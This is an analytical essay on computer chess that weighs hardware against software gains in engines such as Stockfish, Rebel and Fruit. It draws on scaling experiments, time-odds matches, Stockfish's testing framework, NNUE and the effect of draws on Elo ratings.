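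After Christiano posed his question, hippke repeated the work more carefully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). CCRL had rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon, with 15 minutes for 40 moves. The engine searches about 777,000 nodes per second on that processor, so the 3302 rating corresponds to about 17.5 million nodes per move. He played Stockfish 8 against a copy with half the time, then halved both time budgets and played again, twelve times in all.

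| Nodes per move | Rating | Elo lost in the halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476k | 3302 | – |
| 8,738k | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369k | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185k | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092k | 3205 | 35 |
| 546k | 3097 | 108 |
| 273k | 3030 | 67 |
| 137k | 2977 | 53 |
| 68k | 2802 | 175 |
| 34k | 2716 | 86 |
| 17k | 2439 | 277 |
| 9k | 2238 | 201 |
| 4k | 1903 | 335 |

The loss measured at each halving is imprecise. The early halvings were tested with about 100 games each, so chance can move a result by some 40 points either way, more than any of the first four losses. The later ones were tested with 1,000, yet the losses still jump from 53 to 175 and then fall to 86. Very fast play may be the cause, since the smallest budget lasts about half a millisecond per move on a machine of the speed hippke assumed. Overall, the losses clearly grow, from a total of 97 points over the first four halvings to 899 over the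 last four.

Stockfish 8 passes Kasparov's level at around 90,000 nodes per move, about one two-hundredth of the starting number. To find the year when home computers could search that many nodes, hippke looked up Stockfish speeds measured on old processors. His new chart puts Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while the engines of the period needed hardware from about 2006.

The change from 1994 to 1997 may not be a correction. On hippke's list, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searches 6,200 nodes per second. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace behind the 3302 rating, it searches about 140,000 nodes. The table gives a rating of roughly 2977 for that many nodes, well above Kasparov's. However, hippke warned that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few. The new chart shows the newer software about ten years ahead at most, while hippke put the gap in his earlier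 version at more like 15 years.

Computing speed can grow by very different amounts from one decade to the next. In hippke's list, it rises 127-fold from a 386 of 1989 to a Pentium III of 1999, but only about 18-fold per decade from 1999 to 2021. The lead from 1997 to 2006 spans both periods, so the compute saving at Kasparov's level is probably between those two factors. The 2020 essay's estimate of 100- to 1,000-fold looks high.

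### Why the lead narrows on a 386

On still older machines, the gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines of the period shrinks because, according to hippke, no algorithm can do very much on very slow hardware. A 386 from 1989 ran Stockfish at about 1,000 nodes per second. Modern engines save work by searching unpromising moves to a smaller depth, but an engine that can only look a few moves ahead has little depth to cut. Hyatt warned that at such speeds these reductions might reduce a search's effective depth to less than one half-move.

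When the forum thread resumed, Czub, Blass and colleagues (2021) argued over whether Stockfish was any good with so little compute. Blass said that it would play significantly better with some of its pruning switched off, because its developers had designed it for new hardware. His remark supports the adaptation view and implies that the performance of an unmodified Stockfish understates what modern programmers could do with a 386. hippke thought that running Stockfish unchanged might take a few times as much compute as necessary, even on somewhat faster machines.

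Thorsten Czub went much further. He limited Stockfish to the node rate of Mephisto III, an old chess computer that examined 1 to 10 positions per second, and argued that the great advance had been in hardware. Henk Drost objected that engines can't be compared node for node, because Mephisto III did a great deal of work on each position. He said Stockfish 11 would search at least 500 nodes per second on a 386, and he expected it to win easily. Czub agreed that Mephisto III would have no chance if both programs ran on the same old processor.

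Stockfish's developers don't use a 386 for testing, but their fast tests, at about a quarter of a second per move, happen to resemble tournament play on a mid-1990s PC. In *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament* (Petersen, Kock and Lejeune, 2021), Vincent Lejeune measured 1.25 million nodes per second on one core of an older Intel processor, which would give about 310,000 nodes per move in these tests. The 75 MHz Pentium could search that many in 50 seconds, and tournament rules allowed about three minutes per move. Eelco de Groot noticed much the same overlap in the 2016 thread.

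A change that passes the fast test has therefore worked at a node count that computers could reach in 1995. This limits how much of Stockfish's later progress can be adaptation to deeper searches, but not how much can be adaptation to 64-bit processors or larger memories. It may also help explain why Stockfish 8 keeps a large lead on a Pentium but loses much of it on a 386.

### The 1995 world championship

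In December 2021, Christiano used graphs that hippke had made for him to compare the 1995 version of Fritz with Stockfish 8. He chose Stockfish 8 over an NNUE version because he wanted to look only at the compute used during play. He concluded that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used, and that modern hardware would have let a team win for far less than a thousandth of the money. By this measure, software progress was several times less important than hardware progress, although investment in software had grown much faster.

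The software factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, and the hardware factor of 1,000 is about 10. Software would account for at most 36% of the combined doublings, and less if the hardware factor was well above 1,000. At 5.6 doublings over twenty years, better software halved the compute needed for 1995-level play about every three and a half years.

Neither Christiano nor hippke had published a summary of the results at that point, so readers could not check the number of games or the memory settings. The size of the saving also depends on the opponent. Christiano noted that it would be much larger against Deep Blue, which used far more compute than Fritz.

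The figure for Crafty is comparable. According to *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software*, Hyatt ran the 1995 version against one from about fifteen years later on the same hardware and found a gain of 360 Elo. He estimated that Crafty gained 80 Elo per doubling of speed, so a thousandfold increase in speed would have added about 800 Elo, and software would account for about a third of the total improvement. At that rate, 360 Elo equals 4.5 doublings, which means the newer version needed about 1/23 of the computation to play as well as the 1995 version.

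Christiano added, however, that software looks far more important than hardware for reaching the 2015 level of play, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". Whether that is true depends on how well old engines play with more compute. If it is true, the fixed-strength saving is a factor of about 50 at the 1995 level and enormous at the 2015 level.

### What a fiftyfold saving means for peak strength

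A 50-fold saving over twenty years implies a large gain in playing strength even on the old machine. Rebel 6, a strong engine of the same period, was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. In hippke's table, Stockfish 8 reaches about that level with 17,000 nodes per move. If the saving against Rebel was also 50-fold, Stockfish 8 could have searched 850,000 nodes per move on the same computer, which the table rates at around 3150. It would then have been about 700 Elo stronger than Rebel, a lead with which a player scores about 98%. The 700-point figure is rough because the ratings come from different lists.

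The compute saved in reaching an old level of play also doesn't determine how much new software raises the peak. Suppose an old engine plays at 2400 on its original machine and levels off at 2900 with unlimited time, while a new one reaches 2400 with a fiftieth of the compute and 3400 on the largest current machine. The new software cuts the compute needed to reach 2400 by a factor of 50, and it also raises the peak by at least 500 points.

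Adapting software to larger computers can itself raise peak strength. The strongest engines run on 64-bit processors and search millions of nodes per move, so a method that works only under those conditions still makes the strongest play stronger. The adaptation argument is therefore a weak objection to the claim that better software raised peak strength, but a much stronger objection to treating the whole gain on modern machines as a measure of what programmers could have achieved without them.

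### Engines for small machines and the missing experiment

Christiano's first match needs a modern engine that plays as well as possible with very little computing power, and few people have had a reason to write one. In the 2019 thread a member, Ovyron, said that programmers could easily beat Mephisto's play while searching as few nodes, but had no incentive to try, and suggested a $1,000 bounty. Ed Schröder had written some of the strongest engines for 8-bit processors, including a 1993 program for a 5 MHz chip with 64 kilobytes for the program and 8 kilobytes of working memory. Later engines for small devices ran on much more powerful hardware. *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* describes Pocket Fritz 4, which reached grandmaster level in 2009 on a mobile phone. The phone's 528 MHz processor had a higher clock speed than the 1999 Pentium III on hippke's list.

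Hobbyists have therefore mostly moved Stockfish onto old machines. Matthew Hull compiled a version of Stockfish 8 for the 68030 to see how strong programs of about 1990 could have been with the ideas of 25 years later, but he owned none of the period's top programs or machines to test it against. In 2021 Christian Petersen ran Stockfish 13 on an emulated Motorola computer, slowed to about 300 nodes per second. It played an emulated Mephisto Genius, a chess computer with a 68030 processor, and won 52 games, lost 3 and drew 4. Later in the same discussion (Petersen and Morales 2021), he reported a score of 41.5 out of 42 against the Tasc R30, another dedicated chess computer.

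These results suggest that modern methods are useful even on slow processors. But Petersen's Stockfish used NNUE and a small opening book, so it benefited from later computers. Another member also suggested a different emulator that would match the old hardware's speed more accurately. Petersen never reduced Stockfish's computing budget until the match was even, so nobody can calculate from his scores how much computation the newer software saves.

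Christiano noted that hippke's work still lacked the match with the old engine on new hardware, raw data and instructions that others could follow, and tighter control of memory and endgame tables. Hippke attempted the match but found that Fritz had supported the standard interface for automated games only since 2001, so he used Rebel 6 instead. It lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, which shows only that the gap is large. Based on the two engines' published ratings, he expected Rebel to draw about one game in 2,199, so measuring the gap directly would have taken days of computing.

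In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider made a two-way comparison of this kind for SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. They ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

No one appears to have published a chess version that meets all of Christiano's conditions. In October 2025 Czub and colleagues were still proposing tests. Czub wanted a modern program to beat Schröder's 1993 engine on the same 8-bit chip. Whittington suggested limiting a version of Stockfish without NNUE to 64 kilobytes of memory for its tables and playing it against programs from before 2005. He still expected Stockfish to win. The member syzygy replied that his own computer had 2 gigabytes of memory in 2005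 and that Stockfish without NNUE would run well on it.

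## Whether more computing power could have made old engines as strong

In Christiano's second match, the old engine gets more and more compute until it plays as well as the new one. This is the more direct test of whether software raised peak strength. If ten or fifty times the compute is enough, anyone willing to pay for it could have gotten modern-level play from the old engine, and the new software mainly saved money. If even a millionfold increase is not enough, the new software raised peak strength.

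### Belle and the rule of 100 points

Early chess programs that examined every legal move to a fixed depth seemed to gain strength at a steady rate as they got faster. Monroe Newborn suggested that each doubling of speed added about 100 rating points. Searching one ply (a half-move) deeper took about 5.5 times as much work, or nearly two and a half doublings, so his rule implied a gain of about 250 points per ply.

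Ken Thompson's matches between copies of Belle, one searching a ply deeper than the other, seemed to confirm this. In 20-game matches, the copy searching three plies scored 4 points against the copy searching four, which scored 5.5 against the copy searching five. These scores correspond to leads of 241 and 168 Elo points for the deeper copies. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports an average gain of 246 Elo points per ply over depths of three to eight plies. Thompson then played every version from four to nine plies against every other. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply, and there was a slight hint that gains shrank from six plies on.

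If each doubling of compute had always added 100 points, Stockfish 3 could have closed its 379-point gap to Stockfish 13 on CCRL's list with fewer than four doublings, or only about 14 times the compute. But Thompson later recalled that the curve of strength against compute had to flatten somewhere, and that he couldn't tell where because his data came from the steep part.

Other programmers ran similar tests, which Heinz collected. The last row is his own.

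| Published | Program | Gain | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 246 per ply | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | 217 per ply | 20 |
| 1988 | TechMate | 156 per doubling of time | 32 or more |
| 1990 | Hitech | 195 per ply | 16 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 109 per doubling of speed | 50 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 228 per ply | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | about 200 per ply | 80 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6 | 169 per ply, falling to 84 | 1,050 to 3,000 |

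Heinz argued that none of the earlier experiments had enough games to show whether the gains from deeper search were shrinking. By his formula for the margin of error, a score of 14.5 out of 20 is compatible with a true lead of anywhere from about 20 to 430 rating points. He wanted at least 1,000 games per match, and the makers of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, added a self-play feature at his request. Over 14,650 games, going from six plies to seven added 169 points, while going from eleven to twelve added 84. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that an extra ply was worth less at the greatest depths he tested than at the shallowest.

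### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, with its 480 chess chips, is the best-known example of an engine made strong by special hardware. Coding Horror's *Chess* cites an estimate that matching the machine in January 2006 would have taken 24 computers with two dual-core processors each, or 96 cores in all. But the article also says that Deep Fritz, a commercial program, might already have been a match for Deep Blue on a much less powerful computer, because it searched only the strongest lines and so looked about as far ahead. Deep Blue spent much of its time searching bad moves and made up for it with speed.

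A later machine, Hydra, linked 64 computers with Intel Xeon processors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines*, it was considered the best chess computer of its day largely because of this hardware.

Deep Blue's victory shows that hardware could make up for wasteful search at least up to the level of the human world champion. Today's engines play many hundreds of rating points above that level. One result is not enough to estimate how much strength ten times as many chips would have added to Deep Blue.

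### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

hippke ran a direct test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, more time than Stockfish 13, from 2021, and looked for the point at which they played equally well. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute, with a stated uncertainty of 30 to 35.

He then compared this with the improvement in affordable hardware. For less than $1,000, a buyer could get an Intel i7-4770K in 2013 and an AMD 5950X in 2021. Stockfish searches about 10 million positions per second on the first and 78 million on the second, which is roughly three doublings. Stockfish 3 needed five doublings to match the 2021 version, so if desktop processors kept improving at the same rate, it would have caught up in about 2026.

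With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo. hippke pointed out that this is half of the 379-point gap on CCRL's list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish project's own tests. He concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of the progress and better algorithms 50 to 70%.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware and so leave out the gain from faster processors. Going from Stockfish 3 on the 2013 processor to Stockfish 13 on the 2021 processor adds 189 + 379 = 568 points, and hardware accounts for a third of that. If the software gap is 631 points instead of 379, hardware's share is 23%. Counted in doublings, it is three out of eight, or 38%. Software's share is then between 62% and 77%, somewhat higher than hippke's range.

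The Elo figures also fit each other poorly. The first three doublings add 189 points, or 63 each. If five doublings close the whole gap, the last two must add 95 points each for a gap of 379, or 221 each for a gap of 631. But doublings normally add less as the budget grows, so the gap in hippke's games should have been at most about 315 points.

Chance may explain part of the mismatch. hippke recommended at least 100 games per match, and a 100-game result can be off by about 40 points. If the true gain from eight times the compute was 229 points rather than 189, five doublings at the same rate would add about 380, which agrees with CCRL. No plausible error would raise that gain to 631. The range of 30 to 35 for the multiple also looks too narrow, since an error of 40 points at 63 points per doubling changes the multiple by a factor of about 1.5. A single match of 100 games could only place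 it between roughly 20 and 50.

When Rybka 3 was the leading engine, forum members argued about whether a ten-year-old program on a new computer would beat Rybka on a ten-year-old computer. Robert Hyatt said he would not be surprised if the old program won. Blass, in *Hardware vs Software*, expected Rybka to win at tournament speed, while Don Dailey, who wrote the engine Komodo, thought Rybka would lose by a wide margin. By hippke's figures, Stockfish 3 with eight times the compute would still trail Stockfish 13 on the 2013 processor by 126 to 190 points, so Stockfish 13 would score about 67 to 75% against it.

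hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less. He strongly expected the result to hold for longer games, but he did not test any. Stockfish 13 also uses NNUE, so the factor of 32 includes the benefit of computation that other machines did beforehand. NNUE added about 90 points when it arrived, which at 63 points per doubling is a doubling and a half. Taking that away would leave a factor of about 11.

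According to a more recent figure from the Stockfish project, someone upgrading from version 14 to version 17, both of which use a neural network, can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. That is 2.6 doublings in a little over three years, a slightly faster rate than between versions 3 and 13. Nobody outside the project appears to have checked the project's figure.

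Someone who wants desktop-level play can get 32 times the compute by renting a large server, but no such upgrade exists for someone who already owns the largest computer in use. Stockfish 13 on that computer would be stronger than Stockfish 3 on any computer in 2021, provided the old version still needed about 32 times the compute at that scale. The newer software would then have raised peak performance in 2021, even though better hardware alone might have reached the same strength some years later.

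### Rebel's thousand losses

When the two engines are further apart in age, the old one may lose every game, as Rebel 6 did in hippke's 1,000-game match against Stockfish. *Retrospect Match* (Lejeune, 2019) places Rebel 6 near the top of the Swedish list in 1994 and 1995, just behind Chess Genius.

hippke expected Rebel to draw one game in 2,199, based on ratings of 2415 for Rebel and 3544 for Stockfish 13. The Elo formula gives a much higher rate. For a gap of 1,129 points, the weaker player's expected score is

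E = 1 / (1 + 10^(1129/400)) ≈ 0.0015,

or 1.5 points per 1,000 games. If Rebel never wins, all its points come from draws at half a point each. It should therefore draw three games in 1,000, or about one in 333. hippke thought that ten draws would take 15 days of computing on one core, but at this rate they would take a little over two.

Rebel's score of zero still puts a lower limit on the rating gap. If Rebel drew more than 0.3% of its games in the long run, it would have less than a 5% chance of losing 1,000 in a row. Its expected score was therefore probably below 0.15%, which implies a gap of at least about 1,130 points. The published ratings differ by about the same amount, although Rebel earned its 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and should have played better on a modern machine.

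The fast games may be the reason. The settings in hippke's essay allow about 2.1 seconds per move (60 seconds for 40 moves, plus 0.6 seconds per move), compared with three minutes per move on the Swedish list. If Rebel's rating comes from games at that slower pace, the new processor had to be about 85 times as fast as the Pentium just to give Rebel the same computation per move, so Rebel may have had little extra compute in the match.

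Because Rebel lost every game, the result also puts no upper limit on the gap. Rebel could have been 1,200 or 2,000 rating points weaker, so the score can't be used to estimate how much compute it would have needed to catch up. To estimate that, the tester has to keep increasing Rebel's time until it wins or draws a reasonable number of games.

Laskos ran a similarly one-sided match between Houdini and Shredder 7.04, the leading program of early 2003, and Houdini won about 99% of the games. In *10 years of Computer Chess*, Houdini's author Robert Houdart said that Shredder would make fewer mistakes in longer games. That is likely, but a tester would need to measure how many fewer.

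### Matches at 100 and 1,000 times the time

Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess engine Rebel, tested this by giving other engines more time than Stockfish 11. According to *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, each opponent first played 1,000 games against Stockfish at equal time. It then played 800 games with twice the time, and so on until it won or had ten times as much time as Stockfish. In June 2020 Schröder added matches in which former champions and rating-list leaders had 100 times as much. He called the progress "amazing", which suggests that even this was not enough for many of them.

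He also tried giving old engines a better starting position, which Kaufman and Schröder (2020) discussed in the same thread. In ten games at equal time, Stockfish 11 played Black and started either several moves behind or without one or two pawns, a knight or a bishop. Schröder expected the old engines to score at least four points from the games in which Stockfish lacked a knight or bishop. Fruit 2.1 scored 1.5 points from the ten games and Rybka 1.0 scored 2.5, while Komodo 14, a modern engine, scored 8.5. Ten very fast games are a small sample, but they show that Fruit was far behind at equal time.

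Fruit 2.1 lost heavily to the April 2020 version of Stockfish despite having 1,000 times as much time, but this result is harder to check. Roman Zhukov posted it as an image in the discussion among Czub and colleagues, and syzygy, who summarised the match there, gave neither the score nor the number of games. A similar claim in the Stockfish 11 announcement, also with time odds of 1,000 to 1, is about the human world champion, so it is not evidence about old engines.

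Two earlier results bear on whether the Fruit claim is plausible, and they conflict. A thousandfold reduction is about ten halvings, which lower Stockfish 8's rating from 3302 to 2439 in hippke's table. Fruit 2.2.1, a slightly later version than the one in the match, was rated 2776 on the CEGT list. On these figures Fruit should have won easily, even allowing for the about 150 points that Stockfish gained between versions 8 and 11.

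But in the forum's match against Zappa 1.1, a 2016 Stockfish with 1/2400 of its normal time performed at a rating of about 2722. The use of Zappa's CCRL rating implies that Zappa had its normal time, which would make the time odds 2,400 to 1. At 1,000 to 1, Stockfish would have more than twice as much time, worth perhaps 200 points or more at such small budgets. With its later improvements as well, it might lead Fruit by about 300 points and score about 85%.

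I trust the match more than the table here, because hippke's ratings come from adding up games between copies of the same engine, and such games tend to exaggerate differences.

 The Zappa match had only 40 games, though, so the Fruit result is credible in direction while its margin remains unknown.

Even if the result were reliable, it would apply only to the level at which Stockfish played. With a thousandth of Fruit's time, Stockfish was playing extremely fast games, well below its full strength. A saving of more than a thousandfold at that level is much larger than the fiftyfold saving Christiano found for the 1995 championship, and one match without a published score is weak evidence for it. Fruit would need even more compute to equal Stockfish at full strength, but the match doesn't show how much more.

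Giving an old engine 1,000 times the thinking time may also help it less than running it on a computer 1,000 times as powerful. Engines store the positions they have searched in a table in memory, and a long search fills it. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's wiki, describes tests in which Stockfish 15.1 held its strength best when the table stayed less than 30% full. A tester who gives an old engine far more time but no more memory may therefore underestimate how strong it would be on a more powerful computer.

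### Flattening or levelling off

John Kominek measured how the strength of five versions of Stockfish changed as he repeatedly doubled the nodes per move. He used a set of shuffled starting positions, matched his scale to CCRL's, and posted the results in November 2025 in the discussion among Czub and colleagues. The largest gain from any one doubling was 100 Elo for Stockfish 1.31, 150 for version 5, 229 for version 11 and 319 for version 16.

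Kominek found that Stockfish 1.31 searching 67 million nodes per move was still weaker than Stockfish 16 searching 65,536. He equated this thousandfold difference in nodes with about 20 years of faster hardware. Stockfish 16's lead when both versions had 65,536 nodes was much larger than the strength the old version gained from the bigger budget. The work per node changed by a factor of about two between versions, which is too little to alter the conclusion.

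Christiano's remark that old algorithms cannot scale up to modern performance therefore fits the earliest version of Stockfish much better than Stockfish 3, which needed only 32 times the compute in fast games. But needing more than 1,000 times the compute does not show that an old engine can never catch up. Its strength might level off below the new engine's, or it might keep rising, but too slowly for anyone to afford the compute needed to match the new engine.

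hippke's data on Stockfish 8 show how hard it is to tell these apart. At the top of his table, the doubling from 8.7 million to 17.5 million nodes added 14 Elo, and the three doublings before it added 35, 28 and 20. Each gain is about 74% of the previous one. If that pattern continued forever, all further doublings together would add only about 39 points, and Stockfish 8 would level off near 3340. It would never reach the 3544 of Stockfish 13, assuming that the two ratings are on comparable scales.

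If each further doubling of compute instead kept adding 14 points, Stockfish 8 would need about 17 doublings, or 160,000 times the compute, to make up the 242-point difference. But the 14-point figure comes from a match of about 100 games, so the true gain could be as high as 54 points per doubling. At that rate, Stockfish 8 would need only four and a half doublings, or about 22 times the compute. The measurement is therefore consistent with Stockfish 8 closing the gap with a modest increase in compute, closing it only with an impractically large increase, or never closing it.

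Estimates of a ceiling from such data vary widely. In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a thread about Komodo, forum members discussed fitted ceilings of 4500 and 6028 Elo, and one said the ceiling "could be anything". With more data, Dailey estimated 4209.7. In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos expected Komodo to stop gaining at 3700 to 3800, while his fits for Houdini gave more than 4800. Kominek saw a limit close to 4000, which he attributed to draws.

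Dailey said his estimate was just for fun. He doubted that one number could describe chess skill, since engine A may beat B and B may beat C without A beating C. He also argued that real programs would not play perfectly even with unlimited resources, because of the graph history interaction problem. An engine stores one score for a position regardless of how the game reached it, but the earlier moves can matter, for example when a repetition would make the game a draw.

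A better test would play the old engine, with increasing amounts of compute, against a fixed group of newer engines and record the multiple of compute it needs to match each rating. A multiple that stays near 32 would indicate a sideways shift. If the multiple instead kept growing until extra compute added no measurable strength, the old engine would be levelling off.

Such a test needs far more games than hippke played. Reducing an error of 40 points to 4 takes 100 times as many, or about 10,000 games per doubling. If Stockfish 8 searched 35 million nodes per move against a copy searching 17.5 million, a 60-move game would take about 42 minutes on a core that searches 1.25 million nodes per second. Ten thousand games would take that core about 290 days, and each further doubling of the nodes would take twice as long as the last.

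## Whether software gains shrink when engines get more time

Most measurements of software gains come from fast games. An improvement worth 50 points at a quarter of a second per move may be worth much less at three minutes per move, and if its value falls to nothing, it doesn't raise peak strength.

The gains shrink when measured in Elo. Computer Chess Index rates each version of Stockfish at three time limits. Between versions 11 and 18, the engine gained 395 points at the fastest limit, 244 at the middle one and 225 at the slowest. The Stockfish project found the same pattern when it played version 17 against version 14. According to *Useful data*, version 17 led by 108 Elo from balanced openings when each side had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and by 72 when each side had six times as long.

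The newer version may be less useful in long games, or it may be just as useful but the Elo scale may show less of its advantage.

### Stockfish's short and long tests

According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, most changes to the engine must pass a short test, at 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then a long one, at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Long games take about six times as much processor time, so running the short test first reduces the time spent on bad ideas.

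In both tests, Fishtest keeps playing games until the results are about 19 times as likely under one of two assumed gains from the change as under the other. The assumed gains have recently been 0 and 2 points in short tests, and 0.5 and 2.5 points in long tests. These points are on a scale that adjusts for how much results vary from game to game. In short tests, 1 ordinary Elo is about 2 points on that scale.

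A change that only makes the code run faster, without altering any of its decisions, can pass the short test and fail the long one. A 1% speed-up adds 2.10 Elo in short games and 1.43 in long ones, because extra nodes are worth less to an engine that already searches many. Under the pass marks in force when the project measured this, a speed-up had an even chance of passing the short test at 0.24% and the long test at 0.70%. The long test needed a larger speed-up because it required twice as much Elo and each percent of speed added about a third less.

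These rates also affect conversions of Elo into computing time, such as the one the research organisation Epoch AI made for Stockfish's gains in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* A 5 Elo gain is equivalent to a 2.4% speed-up in short games and 3.5% in long ones.

Other changes can lose value because a deeper search makes them unnecessary. For example, a new rule might help the engine detect a threat that it would otherwise find only by searching two moves further. The rule may prevent a blunder in a fast game, but in a slow game the search finds the threat anyway, and the engine still spends time applying the rule.

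One change from autumn 2025 stopped Stockfish from overwriting the stored result of a deep search with a shallow estimate. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records that the change helped the engine find 3,437 forced mates in a set of 6,554 positions, up from 3,337. It passed the test at a short time control after 134,144 games but failed the test at a long one.

That failure suggests, but doesn't prove, that the change was worth less in long games. Its results in the short test work out to a gain of about 2.6 points on Fishtest's scale, which is above the midpoints of the assumptions for both the short test (1 point) and the long test (1.5 points). But the margin of error is nearly 2 points, so the true gain could have been 1 point at both speeds. A 1-point change has an even chance of passing the short test and will fail the long one more often than not.

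### Changes that help only in long games

Some changes do the opposite. In February 2022 the Stockfish developer Michael Chaly submitted new search settings that another contributor had tuned over 150,000 games. The settings let the engine search more moves to extra depth, including moves that looked clearly better than every alternative. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (2022) gives the results at three speeds:

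- In the short test the new settings won 1,194 games and lost 1,398, a loss of about 14 Elo.
- In 30,000 games at the long time limit they gained 3.4 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.8.
- In still longer games they won 1,326 and lost 1,127, a gain of about 16 Elo.

The first and last figures probably exaggerate the effect, since a test that stops as soon as the result looks clear tends to stop during a lucky or unlucky run, but the direction of the effect is plain. Searching one line more deeply leaves less time for the others, and an engine with very little time plays worse as a result.

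Chaly expected the settings to fail the short test but tried them in longer games anyway. The developers would normally have rejected them at the first stage. Using only short tests would therefore favour software that plays well with little thinking time.

Stockfish's developers now guard against gains that shrink when the engine has more time. A comment in the source code marks certain settings as "Scalers", meaning that their effect changes with the time limit. Anyone who changes them must test at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move, or longer. In May 2025, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1832* (2025), Chaly removed a recently accepted change because it didn't seem to work at longer time limits. That August, Stefan Geschwentner noticed that Stockfish had lost strength in very long games. He removed some terms that contributors had tuned in short games, and Next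 Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730* (2025) records that the engine then passed two tests at very long time limits.

Tuning an engine for long games can also slightly weaken it in short ones. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) describes settings that passed both tests in very long games but measured 1.5 ± 1.5 Elo weaker in short games. Rating lists based on fast games may therefore slightly understate how much recent versions have gained in long games.

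Each of these effects is only a few Elo, far too small to explain why Stockfish's lead over its older versions falls by a third or more in longer games.

### The dispute over NNUE and extra computing power

A larger effect seemed to appear after Stockfish adopted NNUE, its small neural network for evaluating positions. On CCRL's list, Stockfish 12 performed no better on eight processor cores than on one, although older engines such as Houdini and Komodo had gained a great deal from extra cores. The Chess for All Ages blog post *Engine Scaling* (January 2021) summarises the resulting argument on TalkChess. Some members blamed CCRL's test procedures, while others suspected that engines with NNUE gain little or nothing from additional computing power.

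Some measurements support the suspicion that software gains shrink when engines get more time. The Stockfish project played versions 7 to 15 against one another in very fast games, once with normal time and once with a 20% time advantage. From unbalanced openings, the extra time was worth about 41 Elo to version 11, the last release without NNUE, and about 25 to version 15. In Computer Chess Index's ratings, version 12 also led version 11 by 168 points in the fastest games but only 90 in the slowest.

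The timing of the decline fits that explanation less well. From the same unbalanced openings, the 20% advantage was still worth 38 Elo to version 12, within the margin of error of version 11's figure. Most of the fall came in later versions, which also used NNUE but were much stronger. With the other two sets of openings, though, the gain fell by about 11 Elo as soon as the engine adopted NNUE.

The project's tests from August 2020 are harder to reconcile with the claim that NNUE engines don't use extra computing power. The network added almost as much playing strength on eight threads with twice the time as it did on one thread, even though the eight-thread match allowed up to 16 times the computation. Both engines in that match had the larger budget, so NNUE's lead would have collapsed if the NNUE version had gained almost nothing from it while the version with the handwritten evaluation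 gained normally.

Stockfish 14 also used NNUE, and it benefited from extra time against version 17, at least at the speeds tested. With 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, starting from unbalanced openings, it trailed by 164 Elo. With eight times as long, while version 17's time stayed the same, it trailed by 46.

Dividing a search among cores wastes some of the work, but not enough to cancel the benefit. The Stockfish project compared one thread with many, counting nodes searched instead of seconds. With 64 threads, Stockfish needed about twice as many nodes to play as well as it did with one, so roughly half the extra work was useful. The games were shorter than those in the project's ordinary short test, and the waste fell as the search budgets grew.

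None of this explains exactly what happened on CCRL's list. One commenter quoted in the blog post thought extra cores would probably produce better chess and also more draws. Draws can keep an improvement from showing up in the ratings.

### Chess without search

Networks that choose moves without search give a clearer example of an improvement at small budgets. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million games. The network learned to predict Stockfish 16's scores for the legal moves in those positions, about 15 billion scores in all. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the best.

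The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs there. In the researchers' tournament, it finished roughly 400 points behind Stockfish 16, which had a twentieth of a second per move. Stockfish would be far stronger at tournament speed, but more time would not change the network's moves.

Replacing search with a network reduces the number of positions examined far more than it reduces the computation. The network evaluates only the few dozen moves it could play next, but each evaluation passes a position through 270 million weights. Stockfish's first NNUE network needed about 18,000 operations for a typical evaluation, so each of the larger network's evaluations takes at least 15,000 times as much computation. Choosing among 35 legal moves therefore takes as much computation as about half a million of those NNUE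 evaluations, which a single core might complete in half a second.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported a network that matched earlier grandmaster-level networks with 30 times less computation. That is a saving at a fixed strength, and the engine still needs search to make use of more time.

### How draws compress ratings

The main objection to reading Stockfish's smaller Elo gains as smaller improvements is that strong engines draw most of their games. Each draw pulls the score towards 50% and the Elo difference towards zero, even when the weaker engine almost never wins.

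Suppose the stronger engine wins 95% of the decisive games, meaning those that one side wins. If d is the fraction of games drawn and w is the stronger engine's share of the decisive games, its score is

E = 1/2 + (1 − d)(w − 1/2).

The table keeps w at 95% and changes only the number of draws in 1,000 games.

| Wins | Losses | Draws | Score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 40 | 200 | 86.0% | 315 |
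| 380 | 20 | 600 | 68.0% | 131 |
| 95 | 5 | 900 | 54.5% | 31 |
| 19 | 1 | 980 | 50.9% | 6 |

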